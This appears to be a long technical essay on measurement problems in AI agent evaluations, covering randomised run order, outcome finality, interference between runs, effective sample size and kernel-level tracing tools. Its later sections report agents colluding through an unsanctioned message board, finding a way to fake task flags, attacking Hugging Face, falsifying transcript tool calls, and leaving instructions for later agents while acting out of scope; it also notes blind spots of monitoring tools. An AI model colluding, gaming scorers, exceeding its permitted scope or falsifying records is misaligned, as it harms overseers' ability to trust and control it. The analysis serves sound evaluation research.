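The additivity assumption is that a given state of the machine adds the same amount of time to whichever program is running. If neither program systematically gets better conditions, the difference between their average disturbances shrinks towards zero as the runs accumulate. A second version, $t = \tau\varepsilon$, suits disturbances that slow every program by the same percentage, and the evaluator then compares the logarithms of the times.

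Melis's simplest design is to pick a program at random before every run. The error then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ runs, no matter how the machine's state changes. Detecting a difference half as large as the biggest possible disturbance takes about 60 runs at 90% confidence, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

Running the programs in pairs, with a random order within each pair, can bias the comparison. Suppose $f$ heats the processor and slows the next run by one second, while $g$ doesn't. Program $g$ always follows $f$ when it runs second in a pair and follows it half the time when it runs first, so $g$ follows $f$ in three quarters of its runs. But $f$ follows itself in only one quarter of its runs. This makes $g$ look half a second slower relative to $f$ than it is, and running more pairs doesn't remove the bias.

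### When the assumption fails for agents

Agent tests usually record whether an agent passed, not how long it took, so equal delays can affect scores differently when there is a deadline. Suppose a task has a 60-minute limit, and one agent needs 20 minutes while another needs 55. A ten-minute delay affects both equally, as Melis assumes, but only the second agent fails.

In Buchanan and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 mini, a 32-fold extension of the time limit shrank the gap between Codex and Terminus-2 by 25 points. The gap would have stayed the same if the extra time had added equally many points in both harnesses. Ordinary delays are far smaller than this extension, but the result shows that agents close to a time limit respond very differently to a change in it than agents far from it.

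Memory shortages also break the assumption. In the Bayesian-network task, a shortage stops the agent that installs large packages but not the one that writes its own mathematics. Packages left over from earlier runs can instead help the agent that needs them. *Scientific Agents* (2026), a study of prompts for scientific tasks, notes that its cloud service kept installed packages when it reused a container, so a later job that needed them could have saved setup time. The researchers hadn't recorded which jobs shared a container, so they couldn't check whether this happened.

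Melis points out that when a hidden state affects two programs differently, even unlimited data may not show which one is better. This can easily happen when programs run at the same time on one machine, because the effects depend on how the runs happen to overlap. Concurrent runs are acceptable on separate, identical machines that don't affect each other.

For agents, the assumption is most plausible when the evaluator compares two versions of one agent that use similar resources and finish well within every limit. Running agents that work in very different ways in random order still shows which did better under the loads that occurred during the test, but the ranking may reverse on a less busy machine.

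## When is a run finished and separate from the next?

Generous time and memory limits help an agent complete its own steps, but they don't control what the processes it started do after it stops. In the bug-fixing test, the background test job may still overwrite the repaired configuration file after the grader has recorded a pass, or leave behind something that affects another run. An evaluator who reports the pass as final and the run as separate assumes that neither will happen.

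Casheekar and Tangirala turn this assumption into two conditions. Outcome finality holds when the available evidence settles the outcome being measured, over a period and within a system boundary that the evaluator chose in advance. The second condition concerns units, where a unit is whatever the analysis counts once, usually a run. Cross-unit separation holds when one run cannot change another's relevant starting conditions or outcome.

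### What the endpoint leaves open

Reaching the endpoint doesn't stop programs the agent has started or delete files, passwords or accounts it has created.

The claim also has to specify when the outcome counts. "The record is visible at the endpoint", "the service saves the record within 24 hours" and "the service eventually saves the record" are three different outcomes. A single check at the endpoint is enough to establish the first, but the other two may need further observation. Similarly, a limit of 30 actions is part of the task if the claim is that an agent succeeds within 30 actions, but if the evaluator only stopped watching at that point, work already under way can still change the result.

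A run can be finished but not separate from the next, or separate but not finished. For example, suppose an agent asks an online service to save a record. If the service acknowledges the request at once but saves the record ten minutes later, the save may happen during the next run, which uses the same service.

| What the evaluator does | Final outcome? | Separate runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at once, with one service for all runs | No | No |
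| Waits for the write, with one service for all runs | Yes | No, because the next run can find the record |
| Scores at once, with an isolated service for each run | No | Yes |
| Waits for the write, with an isolated service for each run | Yes | Yes |

A general assurance that someone cleaned up the environment therefore isn't enough, because the order of events also matters. If the evaluator restores the shared service after five minutes, the pending write arrives five minutes later and puts the record back.

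How a run ends can determine whether it gets graded. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case on the agent leaderboard HAL. For a harness called Generalist, the software graded only conversations that the agent had transferred or the simulated user had closed, and stored all others as failures. Correcting this raised the harness's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed a 13-point gap with another harness.

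### A replay with fixed actions

Casheekar and Tangirala replayed the same tool calls under different rules to show that evaluators' choices alone can change a score. They used the task and tool format of AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, but did not run a model. The calls went to a small web service on the same computer. The service could apply a write after a chosen delay and keep its data from one run to the next.

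The delays were 0, 25, 100 and 250 milliseconds. With five schedules and ten repetitions of each combination, every policy had 200 trials. In the test of finality, a run requested a write and ended when the service acknowledged the request. The researchers then scored it in three ways:

- Snapshot scoring read the service's data immediately.
- Reconciliation waited until the write had reached a final state.
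- Verified cancellation cancelled any pending write and scored the run after confirming that the write could no longer happen.

| Scoring policy | Successes with no delay | Successes with a delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 50 of 200 |
| Reconciliation | 50 of 50 | 150 of 150 | 200 of 200 |
| Verified cancellation | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 50 of 200 |

The control was a write that finished before the tool call returned. With it, the label at the endpoint matched the final label in all 600 trials.

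Snapshot scoring and cancellation both counted 150 failed writes, but for different reasons. Snapshot scoring checked the writes too early, and they later succeeded. The cancelled writes failed only because the evaluator stopped them. Cancellation makes an outcome final by intervening in it, so it is a poor choice when the claim is about what the agent's request would have achieved.

The separation test used pairs of runs. Run A scheduled a write, and run B started with fresh task files and put its own starting value into the service. B passed if that value was still there at scoring. When both runs shared the service's data, A's write replaced B's value in all 150 pairs where the write was delayed. In the other 50 pairs, A wrote without a delay, and B's starting value then overwrote A's.

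Two safeguards, namespacing and a verified reset, reduced the number of affected pairs from 150 of 200 to 0. Namespacing stores each run's values under different keys. A verified reset waits until A's write has reached a final state, then restores B's starting value and checks it before B begins. There were also no affected pairs when A wrote nothing or when B ran before A. Treating each pair as one unit reduced the number of observations from 400 to 200 but did not change the 150 affected pairs.

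These counts don't measure how common the problem is. Casheekar and Tangirala imposed both the delays and the sharing, and 75% of pairs were affected because three of the four delays were nonzero. With nine nonzero delays out of ten, the same mechanism would have affected 90%. The repetitions show that the timing was reproducible, but they aren't a sample of real benchmarks. The delays were also so short that a grader that took a second to start would have detected every write, although it would still miss the effects of a test job that runs for another six minutes.

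### Scoring unfinished work

Casheekar and Tangirala's rule is that an evaluator should assign a final label only after blocking each relevant effect, following it to its end, or bounding it tightly enough that it can't change the label. For instance, if the background job can write only to a log that the hidden tests never read, the pass is final even while the job runs. If any relevant effect meets none of these conditions, the evaluator should report the run as unresolved.

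Gao (2026), in *AgentEval*, a system for assessing agents that change stored data, reports unresolved runs as a range. With $n_+$ successes, $n_?$ unresolved runs and $N$ runs in total, the success rate lies in

$$\left[\frac{n_+}{N},\ \frac{n_+ + n_?}{N}\right]$$

If we treat the 150 delayed writes in the snapshot condition as unresolved, the success rate could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. Counting them as failures would give 25%, and leaving them out would give 100% of the remaining 50. This range is not a confidence interval, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't narrow it. To narrow it, the evaluator would have to find out what happened to the delayed writes.

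The range bounds the true success rate only if every unresolved run has a definite outcome. A run with a delayed write has one, because the write either happens or doesn't, but runs of some of Gao's tasks may not. These tasks required an agent to get an answer from the person making the request. In one condition no trusted answer was available, so it may be unclear what the agent should have done. Of the six runs completed in that condition, a check of the goal alone marked all as failures, while the full check marked one as a failure and five as unresolved.

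Waiting also has a drawback, because under reconciliation an agent that confirms its write before reporting success gets the same score as one that never checks. Some benchmarks therefore make the delay part of the task. *AsyncTool* (2026) simulates slow tools and tests whether an agent can work on something else in the meantime. *Async-RBench* (2026) has 200 tasks in which late results can change an earlier decision. In one task, the agent archives an invoice whose details arrive after it has checked the folder and the summary table. An evaluator who waited on the agent's behalf would remove the difficulty these benchmarks are meant to test.

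### Termination detection

Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem since the 1970s, which is how to tell when a computation shared by many machines has finished. A machine may be idle because everything is finished or because a message is still on its way. Mittal, Venkatesan and Peri give the usual definition, that a computation has terminated when all processes are passive and all channels between them are empty. An agent's endpoint shows only that one process, the loop that asks the model for actions, has stopped.

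Checking the processes one at a time can also mislead. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) illustrates this with two processes that pass a single token back and forth. An observer who checks the channel before the first process sends the token, then checks both processes while the token is in transit, finds no token. An observer who checks the processes before the token is sent and the channel afterwards can count it twice. Similarly, an evaluator who finds a job queue empty just before the agent submits a job, then finds the agent idle just afterwards, could miss the job.

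Chandy and Lamport call termination a stable property, meaning one that stays true once it has become true. If $y(S)$ means that the property holds in state $S$, then

$$y(S) \Rightarrow y(S') \quad \text{for every state } S' \text{ reachable from } S$$

Outcome finality requires only the claimed result to be permanent. A repair can be final even if a web server runs forever, provided the server can't affect the repair.

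Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) devised a way to detect termination when one machine starts the work and others may delegate parts of it. Every message must eventually receive a signal in return. Each machine keeps two counts: $C$, the messages it has received but not yet answered with a signal, and $D$, the messages it has sent that still await one. It may send a signal only if

$$C > 1 \quad \text{or} \quad (C = 1 \text{ and } D = 0)$$

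A machine therefore holds back its last signal until it has received signals for all the work it delegated. It must send that last signal to the machine that first gave it work. When the starting machine's $D$ returns to zero, the whole computation has ended. Dijkstra and Scholten prove that this $D$ always returns to zero within a bounded number of steps after the work ends, and never earlier.

In the bug-fixing test, a subagent that had started a test job would have to wait until the job ended before sending its signal. The subagent's summary can't serve as this signal, because the subagent can return it while the job is still running. The method also needs every participant to cooperate and to send only finitely many messages. An outside web service that acknowledges a request may never report the outcome.

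### Ten public protocols

Casheekar and Tangirala also checked whether readers can tell from published benchmark protocols whether the two conditions are met. They reviewed the papers and official documentation available for ten benchmarks on 15 August 2026. "Explicit" means that a public source states the rule and the resources it covers, and "partial" means that the scope or the evidence is incomplete.

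| Benchmark | Unfinished work | Reset or deliberate retention | Evidence for separate scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| WorkArena (office software) | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| OSWorld (desktop computers) | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | Partial | Explicit | Explicit |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Not applicable | Explicit | Explicit |
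| ToolSandbox (tool use in conversation) | Not applicable | Explicit | Partial |
| TheAgentCompany (simulated workplace) | Not reported | Partial | Partial |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | Not reported | Partial | Partial |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| AgentCanary (agent security) | Partial | Explicit | Explicit |

Eight protocols specify what they reset or keep, but none gives a full rule for unfinished work. RE-Bench lets agents run long computations and background processes, but its public sources don't specify what happens to live processes when time runs out. SWE-bench has a time limit and a cleanup option, but its documentation doesn't establish that every process has ended before grading. This problem doesn't arise in τ-bench and ToolSandbox, because ordinary Python functions make the relevant changes without background operations.

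Evidence for scoring runs separately is often incomplete because a reset covers only part of the environment. OSWorld returns its virtual machine to a saved state before each task, but its documentation doesn't cover services outside that machine. *TRACE* (2026), a study of agents that follow a moving target, gives a more specific rule by listing what its corrected evaluator clears between episodes, including stored images, the last action and the last predicted path.

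One reviewer assigned all the codes, and nobody recoded them independently. Casheekar and Tangirala picked five of the benchmarks because their descriptions mention persistent services, long computations or system monitoring, so the sample can't show how common these gaps are in other benchmarks. Private versions may also have safeguards that the documents omit. Good documentation doesn't guarantee a correct score either. τ-bench is the only benchmark in the table without a gap, but Chen found that its grader leaves the reference solution in the database.

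A protocol also needs a rule for what counts as one run. In *Accelerate Bench*, if an outside service interrupts a run, it can resume as a continuation, which keeps the earlier history but gets a new eight-hour limit. In an early set of 842 runs, 91 were continuations, and ten of these took more than eight hours when combined with the runs they continued. Because the benchmark publishes this rule, readers can decide whether such a pair still counts as an eight-hour attempt.

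### The open-effects record

An ordinary log records an agent's requests, but often not what happened to them afterwards. Casheekar and Tangirala propose adding an open-effects record, in which the evaluator makes an entry for each operation or resource that may stay active, change later or reach another run. The evaluator updates the entry at the endpoint and after every attempt to check or remove the effect.

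The last column below is an invented entry for the background test job. It assumes that the package server keeps a copy of every component the job downloads.

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run and task | Identifiers of the run, the task and any larger group | Run 17 of 40, bug in the reporting module |
| Initiating event | The action, its time and its details | Step 112, minute 48: the agent starts the full test suite |
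| Resource and controller | What may change, and which system controls it | Test process and configuration file, controlled by the container's operating system |
| Observation handle | An identifier for checking the effect directly | Process 4127 |
| Effect status | Pending, succeeded, failed, cancellation requested, cancelled, persistent or unknown | Pending at minute 50; succeeded at minute 56 |
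| Possible transition | What could still happen, and for how long it matters | Until it ends, the job may overwrite the configuration file |
| Cross-run scope | Any route by which another run could meet the effect | Components that the job adds to the package server's cache |
| Verification | The latest system check, its time and its source | Minute 56: the system lists no process 4127 or child processes, and the repaired file is unchanged |
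| Analysis disposition | How the analysis treats the effect | Closed for the repair; runs still connected through the cache |

In this example, the evaluator can call the repair final once the job has ended and nothing else can change the repair. To count the forty runs separately, the evaluator also needs either evidence that the cache didn't affect any of them or an analysis that accounts for the connection between them.

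The status field distinguishes a requested cancellation from a confirmed one, since a service may accept a cancellation request and still complete the write. The disposition field is separate because decisions about the analysis, such as grouping two runs or reporting one as unresolved, don't change the system, where the write is still pending.

### Cost and open internet access

To keep such a record, someone has to add monitoring to the tools, query each handle after the endpoint and keep machines running in the meantime. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that interactive tests are already expensive to run and hard to audit, especially for small research groups. They ask evaluators to report stopping rules, persistence and reset conditions, which probably takes much less work than tracking every effect. Casheekar and Tangirala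 illustrate their record with the replay but report no trial of it in a live benchmark, so the work it requires and the share of effects it would miss are unknown.

The amount of evidence needed can depend on the environment. A coding test needs only a short account if each run has its own container and repository, outgoing network access is off, every relevant process has ended before scoring, and later runs reuse nothing. The evaluator can also hold back a run's effects. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes in a shadow copy and keeps outward-facing actions in an outbox until it has validated the whole task. The system was designed to contain harmful actions, but an evaluator could use the outbox as a list of pending effects. The outbox would work badly for some tasks, because an agent can't receive a reply to an email that hasn't been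 sent.

With open internet access, no list of the routes between runs can be complete. An agent might post a question on a public forum, where a stranger answers it a week later and another agent finds both. Evaluators cannot find out from the forum who has read the post, and an empty monitoring record would not rule out that another agent had. Such routes are a practical concern. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a cyber test in which the UK AI Security Institute found that later runs had used instructions left by an earlier agent.

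Evaluators can switch off the internet, but this changes the task for an agent that is supposed to use it. If they leave it on, they have to say which routes they checked and limit their claim to those. For the bug-fixing test, they could report that the repair passed the hidden tests at the endpoint and that no process in the container could still change the repair. They would also report that they did not trace effects on outside websites.

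## What happens to the statistics when runs influence each other?

When forty bug-fixing runs share a package server or can reach the same public forum, an evaluator often can't rule out that one run affected another. Evaluators usually average the forty results anyway and attach a margin of error. If the runs did affect each other, that margin is usually too small, and the average can also differ from what separate runs would have produced.

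### The no-interference assumption

Researchers who study cause and effect ask how the same patient, pupil or program would have done under a different treatment. Let $z_i$ be the treatment that unit $i$ receives and $Y_i$ its outcome. In principle, the outcome could depend on every unit's treatment, which we would write as $Y_i(z_1, \dots, z_n)$. The no-interference assumption is that only the unit's own treatment matters:

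$$Y_i(z_1, \dots, z_n) = Y_i(z_i)$$

Vaccination is the textbook exception, because a vaccinated neighbour is less likely to infect you.

In an agent test, the unit is usually a run, and the treatment is the model or harness being assessed. Casheekar and Tangirala point out that if run B can use a password, file, message or stored value that run A produced, B's conditions depend on A, even though B has its own run number.

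Interference can reverse a practical conclusion. Suppose an evaluator compares an old and a new coding agent on one package server, and the new agent downloads so much that it slows every run. If a share $s$ of the runs use the new agent, it passes $70 - 20s$ percent of its tasks and the old agent passes $60 - 20s$ percent. In a test with half the runs each, the new agent wins by 60% to 50%. But if a company replaced all its old agents with new ones, its pass rate would fall from 60% to 50%. The test correctly measured how the two agents perform side by side, but the company needed to compare running only the new agent with running only the old one.

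Runs can also be correlated without interference, as when two runs fail because of the same provider outage. Casheekar and Tangirala's condition of cross-unit separation covers only effects that pass from one run to another, so runs can meet it and still be correlated. A margin of error has to account for both sources of correlation.

### What separate runs contribute

Let each run score 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The variance of the average over $n$ runs is

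$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(Y_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(Y_i, Y_j)\right]$$

If the runs are independent, every covariance is zero, and the variance of the score is $p(1-p)/n$ when each run passes with probability $p$. With 1,000 runs and a score near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.1 points either way. But the second sum has 999,000 covariances, so even tiny ones can add up to more than the first sum.

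Metrics of repeated success are even more fragile. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ independent attempts at a task. An agent that solves a task 60% of the time has a pass^3 of $0.6^3$, or about 22%. Suppose a successful first run leaves its solution where the next two runs find and copy it. All three then succeed whenever the first does, which is 60% of the time. The agent appears almost three times as reliable, though it is no better at the task. Casheekar and Tangirala note that the evaluator can still compute the formula in such a case, but the result is no longer the probability that $k$ independent trials all succeed.

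### Effective sample size

How much precision do connected runs cost? Suppose that $n$ runs fall into equal groups of $m$. Any two runs in the same group have correlation $\rho$, and runs in different groups have no connection. If a single run's score has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of one group has variance

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

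There are $n/m$ unconnected groups, so the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would give the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 runs in groups of 50 and $\rho = 0.1$, the effective sample size is $1000/5.9$, or about 169. The standard error near a 50% score rises from 1.6 to 3.8 points. If the evaluator tests two models this way and one leads by five points, the lead would be 2.2 standard errors with independent runs but only 0.9 with connected runs.

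A correlation of 0.1 is easy to overlook. Near a 50% score, it means that two runs from the same group have the same result 55% of the time instead of 50%. How much it matters depends on the size of the groups:

| Group size | Effective number of runs, out of 1,000 | Standard error near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 714 | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 169 | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15.9 points |

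Adding runs to existing groups soon stops helping. Twenty groups with $\rho = 0.1$ can never give more precision than $20/0.1 = 200$ independent runs, however large the groups are. To gain more, the evaluator needs more groups.

Even the last row of the table is optimistic, because it assumes that $\rho$ is known. Evaluators estimate $\rho$ by comparing the variation between groups with the variation within them, which requires more than one group. An evaluator whose 1,000 runs all share one server would have to guess $\rho$ or count the whole test as one observation.

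### A wider interval around the wrong number

Effective sample size corrects only the precision of a score. Suppose agents would pass 50% of tasks alone, but hints from other runs raise every agent's chance to 60%. Let $p$ be the pass rate without contact and $\delta$ the increase. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{Y} - p)^2\right] = \delta^2 + \frac{(p+\delta)(1-p-\delta)}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

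More runs, in more groups, shrink the second term but not the first. With 169 effective runs, a typical 95% interval would span about 53% to 67%. This interval is wide and accounts for the correlation, but it still excludes the 50% that the evaluator wanted to measure.

Counting connected runs as one unit doesn't remove the bias, as Casheekar and Tangirala's replay of fixed tool calls showed. A low correlation doesn't rule out bias either, because hints that help every agent equally can raise the average without making the results more alike.

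### Eight copies of one model

An experiment with copies of one model illustrates the shift and why it is hard to see in the correlation. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, object to the practice of creating many agents from one model, letting them talk, and then counting each agent as a separate observation. They gave eight agents the same model (Qwen3-122B-FP8), system prompt and sampling settings. The agents had to divide a budget, which was a community grant in one scenario and money for a firm's move to automation in the other. Half of them received one private brief, and half received another with different priorities.

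In the main condition, the agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds, always with a partner from their own half. One control group received the briefs but held no conversations. Another wrote privately for 30 rounds, with the same number of requests to the model as in the main condition.

Before and after, every agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire that had nothing to do with budgets. If $s_{if}$ is agent $i$'s score on trait $f$, from 1 to 5, the agent's drift is

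$$d_i = \sum_{f=1}^{5} \left| s_{if}^{\text{after}} - s_{if}^{\text{before}} \right|$$

Zheng and colleagues averaged the drift over the eight agents and counted each group of eight as a single observation.

| Condition | Groups per scenario | Mean drift, community grant | Mean drift, automation budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 5 | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Brief and private writing | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |
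| Brief and conversation | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |

Compared with the brief alone, conversation raised the drift by 0.917 in one scenario (p = 0.0008) and 0.912 in the other (p = 0.0039). Each effect is about one standard deviation, but only 0.18 points per trait. The difference remained when the researchers repeated the questionnaire with random sampling turned off. The difference averaged over the two scenarios was also positive for each of five other models, with three groups per condition.

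The private-writing control weakens the claim in the paper's title. About three quarters of the extra drift also appeared in agents that had no partner. The remaining drift, 0.230 in one scenario and 0.200 in the other, isn't statistically significant in either. So the experiment is good evidence that a long history changes a model's later answers, but weaker evidence that contact with other agents adds much. The experiment also matched the two conditions only on the number of requests, not on the amount of text.

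More surprisingly, the estimated correlation within groups was lower among agents that had talked than among agents that had only read the brief. It was −0.079 compared with 0.129 for the community grant, and 0.034 compared with 0.043 for the automation budget. The largest design effect in the study, 1.9, therefore comes from agents that never spoke to each other. In the community-grant scenario, the formula gives an effective sample size of 21 for the 40 agents that only read the brief, and 64 for the 64 agents that talked.

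With five to eight groups per condition, these estimates are very rough, and the agents that talked may well have been dependent in ways that don't show up in them. Zheng and colleagues are right to count a group with a shared history as one observation. But an evaluator who looked only at the correlation would have found nothing wrong with the community-grant conversations, even though the average there had more than doubled.

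Zheng and colleagues measured the effect with a questionnaire designed for people, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how far a coding score would move. They also measured it immediately after the last round and don't know how long it lasts.

### Which deployments let runs communicate?

Unlike the agents in that experiment, agents in most capability tests aren't supposed to talk to each other, and whether they can depends on the setup. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab (2026) looked for unintended connections in evaluation software. They examined 14 deployment cases in 15 public repositories, covering coding, command-line, browser, desktop, mobile and business agents. They read the code and documentation for possible connections and tested selected mechanisms with five probes on their own machines.

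They distinguish a verified transfer, where a probe sent new information from one run's environment and read it in another's, from a candidate channel, where the code merely suggests that information could pass. These are the main cases:

| Deployment | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent with default Docker containers | Information passed from one container to another | Verified by a probe |
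| SWE-bench Pro, scoring stage | One attempt could overwrite files in a workspace it shared with another attempt | Verified by a probe |
| WebArena through BrowserGym and AgentLab | Runs may share website data and accounts | Candidate channel, from the code |
| Harbor with Docker | A direct connection between two environments failed | Separation checked by a probe |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | Two runs loaded independent copies of the data | Separation checked by a probe |
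| Inspect, generated Docker templates | The templates switch off the network | Separation specified in the code |

In the mini-SWE-agent probe, the researchers generated three new markers and, before sending each one, confirmed that the receiving container had no copy and couldn't read one. All three arrived unchanged. When the researchers switched off the receiver's network, the transfer failed. Two runs in separate containers can therefore still exchange information.

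In the WebArena case, separate browser sessions can still use the same website database. The software prevents some overlaps by running tasks in dependency order and not running repeats in parallel. But a change to the database can outlast the run that made it, so one run could still affect another that starts after it ends.

Even after a verified transfer, a score would change only if one agent discovered the path and left something useful there, and another agent found it and acted on it. Wu and colleagues tested only the path, using no model and giving the probe the other container's address. They also chose the deployments deliberately, so two verified paths in this sample don't show how common such paths are.

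The audit shows that a benchmark's name is not enough to tell whether its runs are separate. Published setups for coding benchmarks run agents in local containers or on various cloud services, which isolate runs differently. Two laboratories could therefore report the same number of runs on the same benchmark but have very different effective sample sizes.

### OpenAI's ExploitGym runs of July 2026

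In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified software vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents also took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

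This means the participants' results no longer describe agents working alone. Within hours, agents on the board had a way to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks without exploiting the vulnerability. They thought they couldn't use it, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues understood, OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check, so the agents could have passed. Other agents worked together on the intended solutions, and some formed teams with agents that had the same task. A pass from such a team would be weak evidence of what one agent can do.

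Communication could also lower scores. Some agents volunteered to run experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but could give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues saw several cases in which an agent crashed, broke or ended its own run this way. An evaluator therefore can't assume that contact between agents raised the scores.

Comparing participants with the other agents wouldn't settle the question. The agents that noticed the others by looking for a way around the test usually had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so their lower success rate would partly reflect those tasks. Batches launched at different times aren't independent repetitions either, because agents that started on 10 and 11 July could read what earlier agents had posted.

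If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 participants were at most 6% of them, so changing all their results would directly move the overall average by at most about 6 points. But a search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 runs of one internal OpenAI model and only 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the internal model had only a few thousand runs in total, its score could have moved much further.

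The effective number of runs is harder to estimate. The main board connected all 1,200 agents, and nobody has measured $\rho$. If $\rho$ were 0.1, the 1,200 runs would provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. The connections were also less uniform than the formula requires, because some agents coordinated many others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

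### What the investigators could and couldn't examine

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. The investigators state that their report notes anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They couldn't query the internal model that was mainly involved, and they had to ask OpenAI for data because they had no direct access to its infrastructure.

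The investigators worked from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. To check coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. From this they estimate that their transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A small share of the communication took place elsewhere, and some transcripts contain actions that agents had falsified. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time.

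The counts of agents and messages are probably close enough for the statistical point, which would hardly change if the true number of participants were 1,100 or 1,300. The bigger obstacle is the lack of a comparable group of isolated agents, since OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for use of the board or signs of the intrusion. The investigation's seven agreed questions also covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning, not the effect on scores. The findings establish that a large group of runs was connected, but not what those agents would have scored alone.

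### Material left for later agents

Agents can affect each other even when they run at different times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found such a case in its own cyber tests, in which seven models made 122 runs on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

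A run that starts with another agent's accounts and instructions is not a fresh attempt, which also affects how to count misbehaviour. AISI identified 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the 122 runs. That is 8% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. But AISI stresses that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Most came from one sustained line of activity by an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5. If some runs went out of scope only because of what an earlier agent had left, fewer than ten cases arose independently, and the interval is too narrow.

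Comparisons between models have the same weakness. The reported figures imply that 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of scope, against 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small counts and treats every run as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.02. Suppose, for illustration, that three of the nine Mythos runs would have stayed within scope without the earlier material. Counting those three as within scope raises the p-value to about 0.12.

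In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. This could also have made several agents go wrong in the same way, even if none had seen another's messages. To separate this common cause from interference, an evaluator has to find out which runs had the faulty prompt and which read the material on GitHub.

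## How can evaluators detect activity they did not plan for?

An evaluator needs a record of what each run did to find out which runs read a message on GitHub. An open-effects record covers only the effects someone thought to enter. In the bug-fixing test, a script might start a second test job that nobody expected, or a neighbouring run might leave a file in a shared folder. Evaluators can look for such activity directly, or infer it when results change while every recorded condition stays the same.

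### Records from outside the agent

Evaluators can start with the transcript, which lists the agent's messages and tool calls. But if the agent runs a script, the transcript shows only the command and its output, not the processes that the script started. Agents can also tamper with transcripts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts in the July 2026 incident contained tool calls that agents had falsified, and the data also missed a small share of the agents' activity.

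A more reliable record comes from the kernel, the core of the operating system, because programs have to go through it to start a process, open a file or send data. Linux has a feature called eBPF that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to combine the decrypted traffic between an agent and its model with a record of the agent's process, file and network events. It links a model response to an action if the action came from a process descended from the agent, followed the response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or shares text with the response, such as a file name.

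Zheng, Yu and colleagues tried AgentSight on six Claude Code subagents working on one repository and found that locked files sometimes forced the interface and testing subagents to wait and retry. The main conversation might show only that the subagents were slow.

AgentSight keeps only events from the agent's own processes and their descendants, so it can lose track of information that an unrelated program picks up from a file. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, close this gap by marking processes and files. The agent starts with a mark, which spreads by four rules:

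- A new process inherits its parent's mark.
- A marked process marks any file it writes.
- A marked file marks any process that reads it.
- When a marked process ends, its parent receives the mark.

In the main test of Agent-Warden, an agent started a script that wrote and renamed a file, which an independent program then read. Langfuse, a tool that records events inside agent software, could not trace the activity past the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs. It also linked the agent to a file access that happened tens of seconds after the agent's main task ended.

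Cui and colleagues designed this chain themselves, so the 120 successes show that the tool reliably follows a known route but don't show how many unknown routes it would find. The tool doesn't yet follow network connections, shared memory or files that a program maps directly into memory. In the bug-fixing test, it could follow the background job's ordinary file changes but would lose information that passed through the package server. The fourth rule can also cause false alarms, because a parent process receives the mark even if it uses nothing its child produced.

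### Reading the logs

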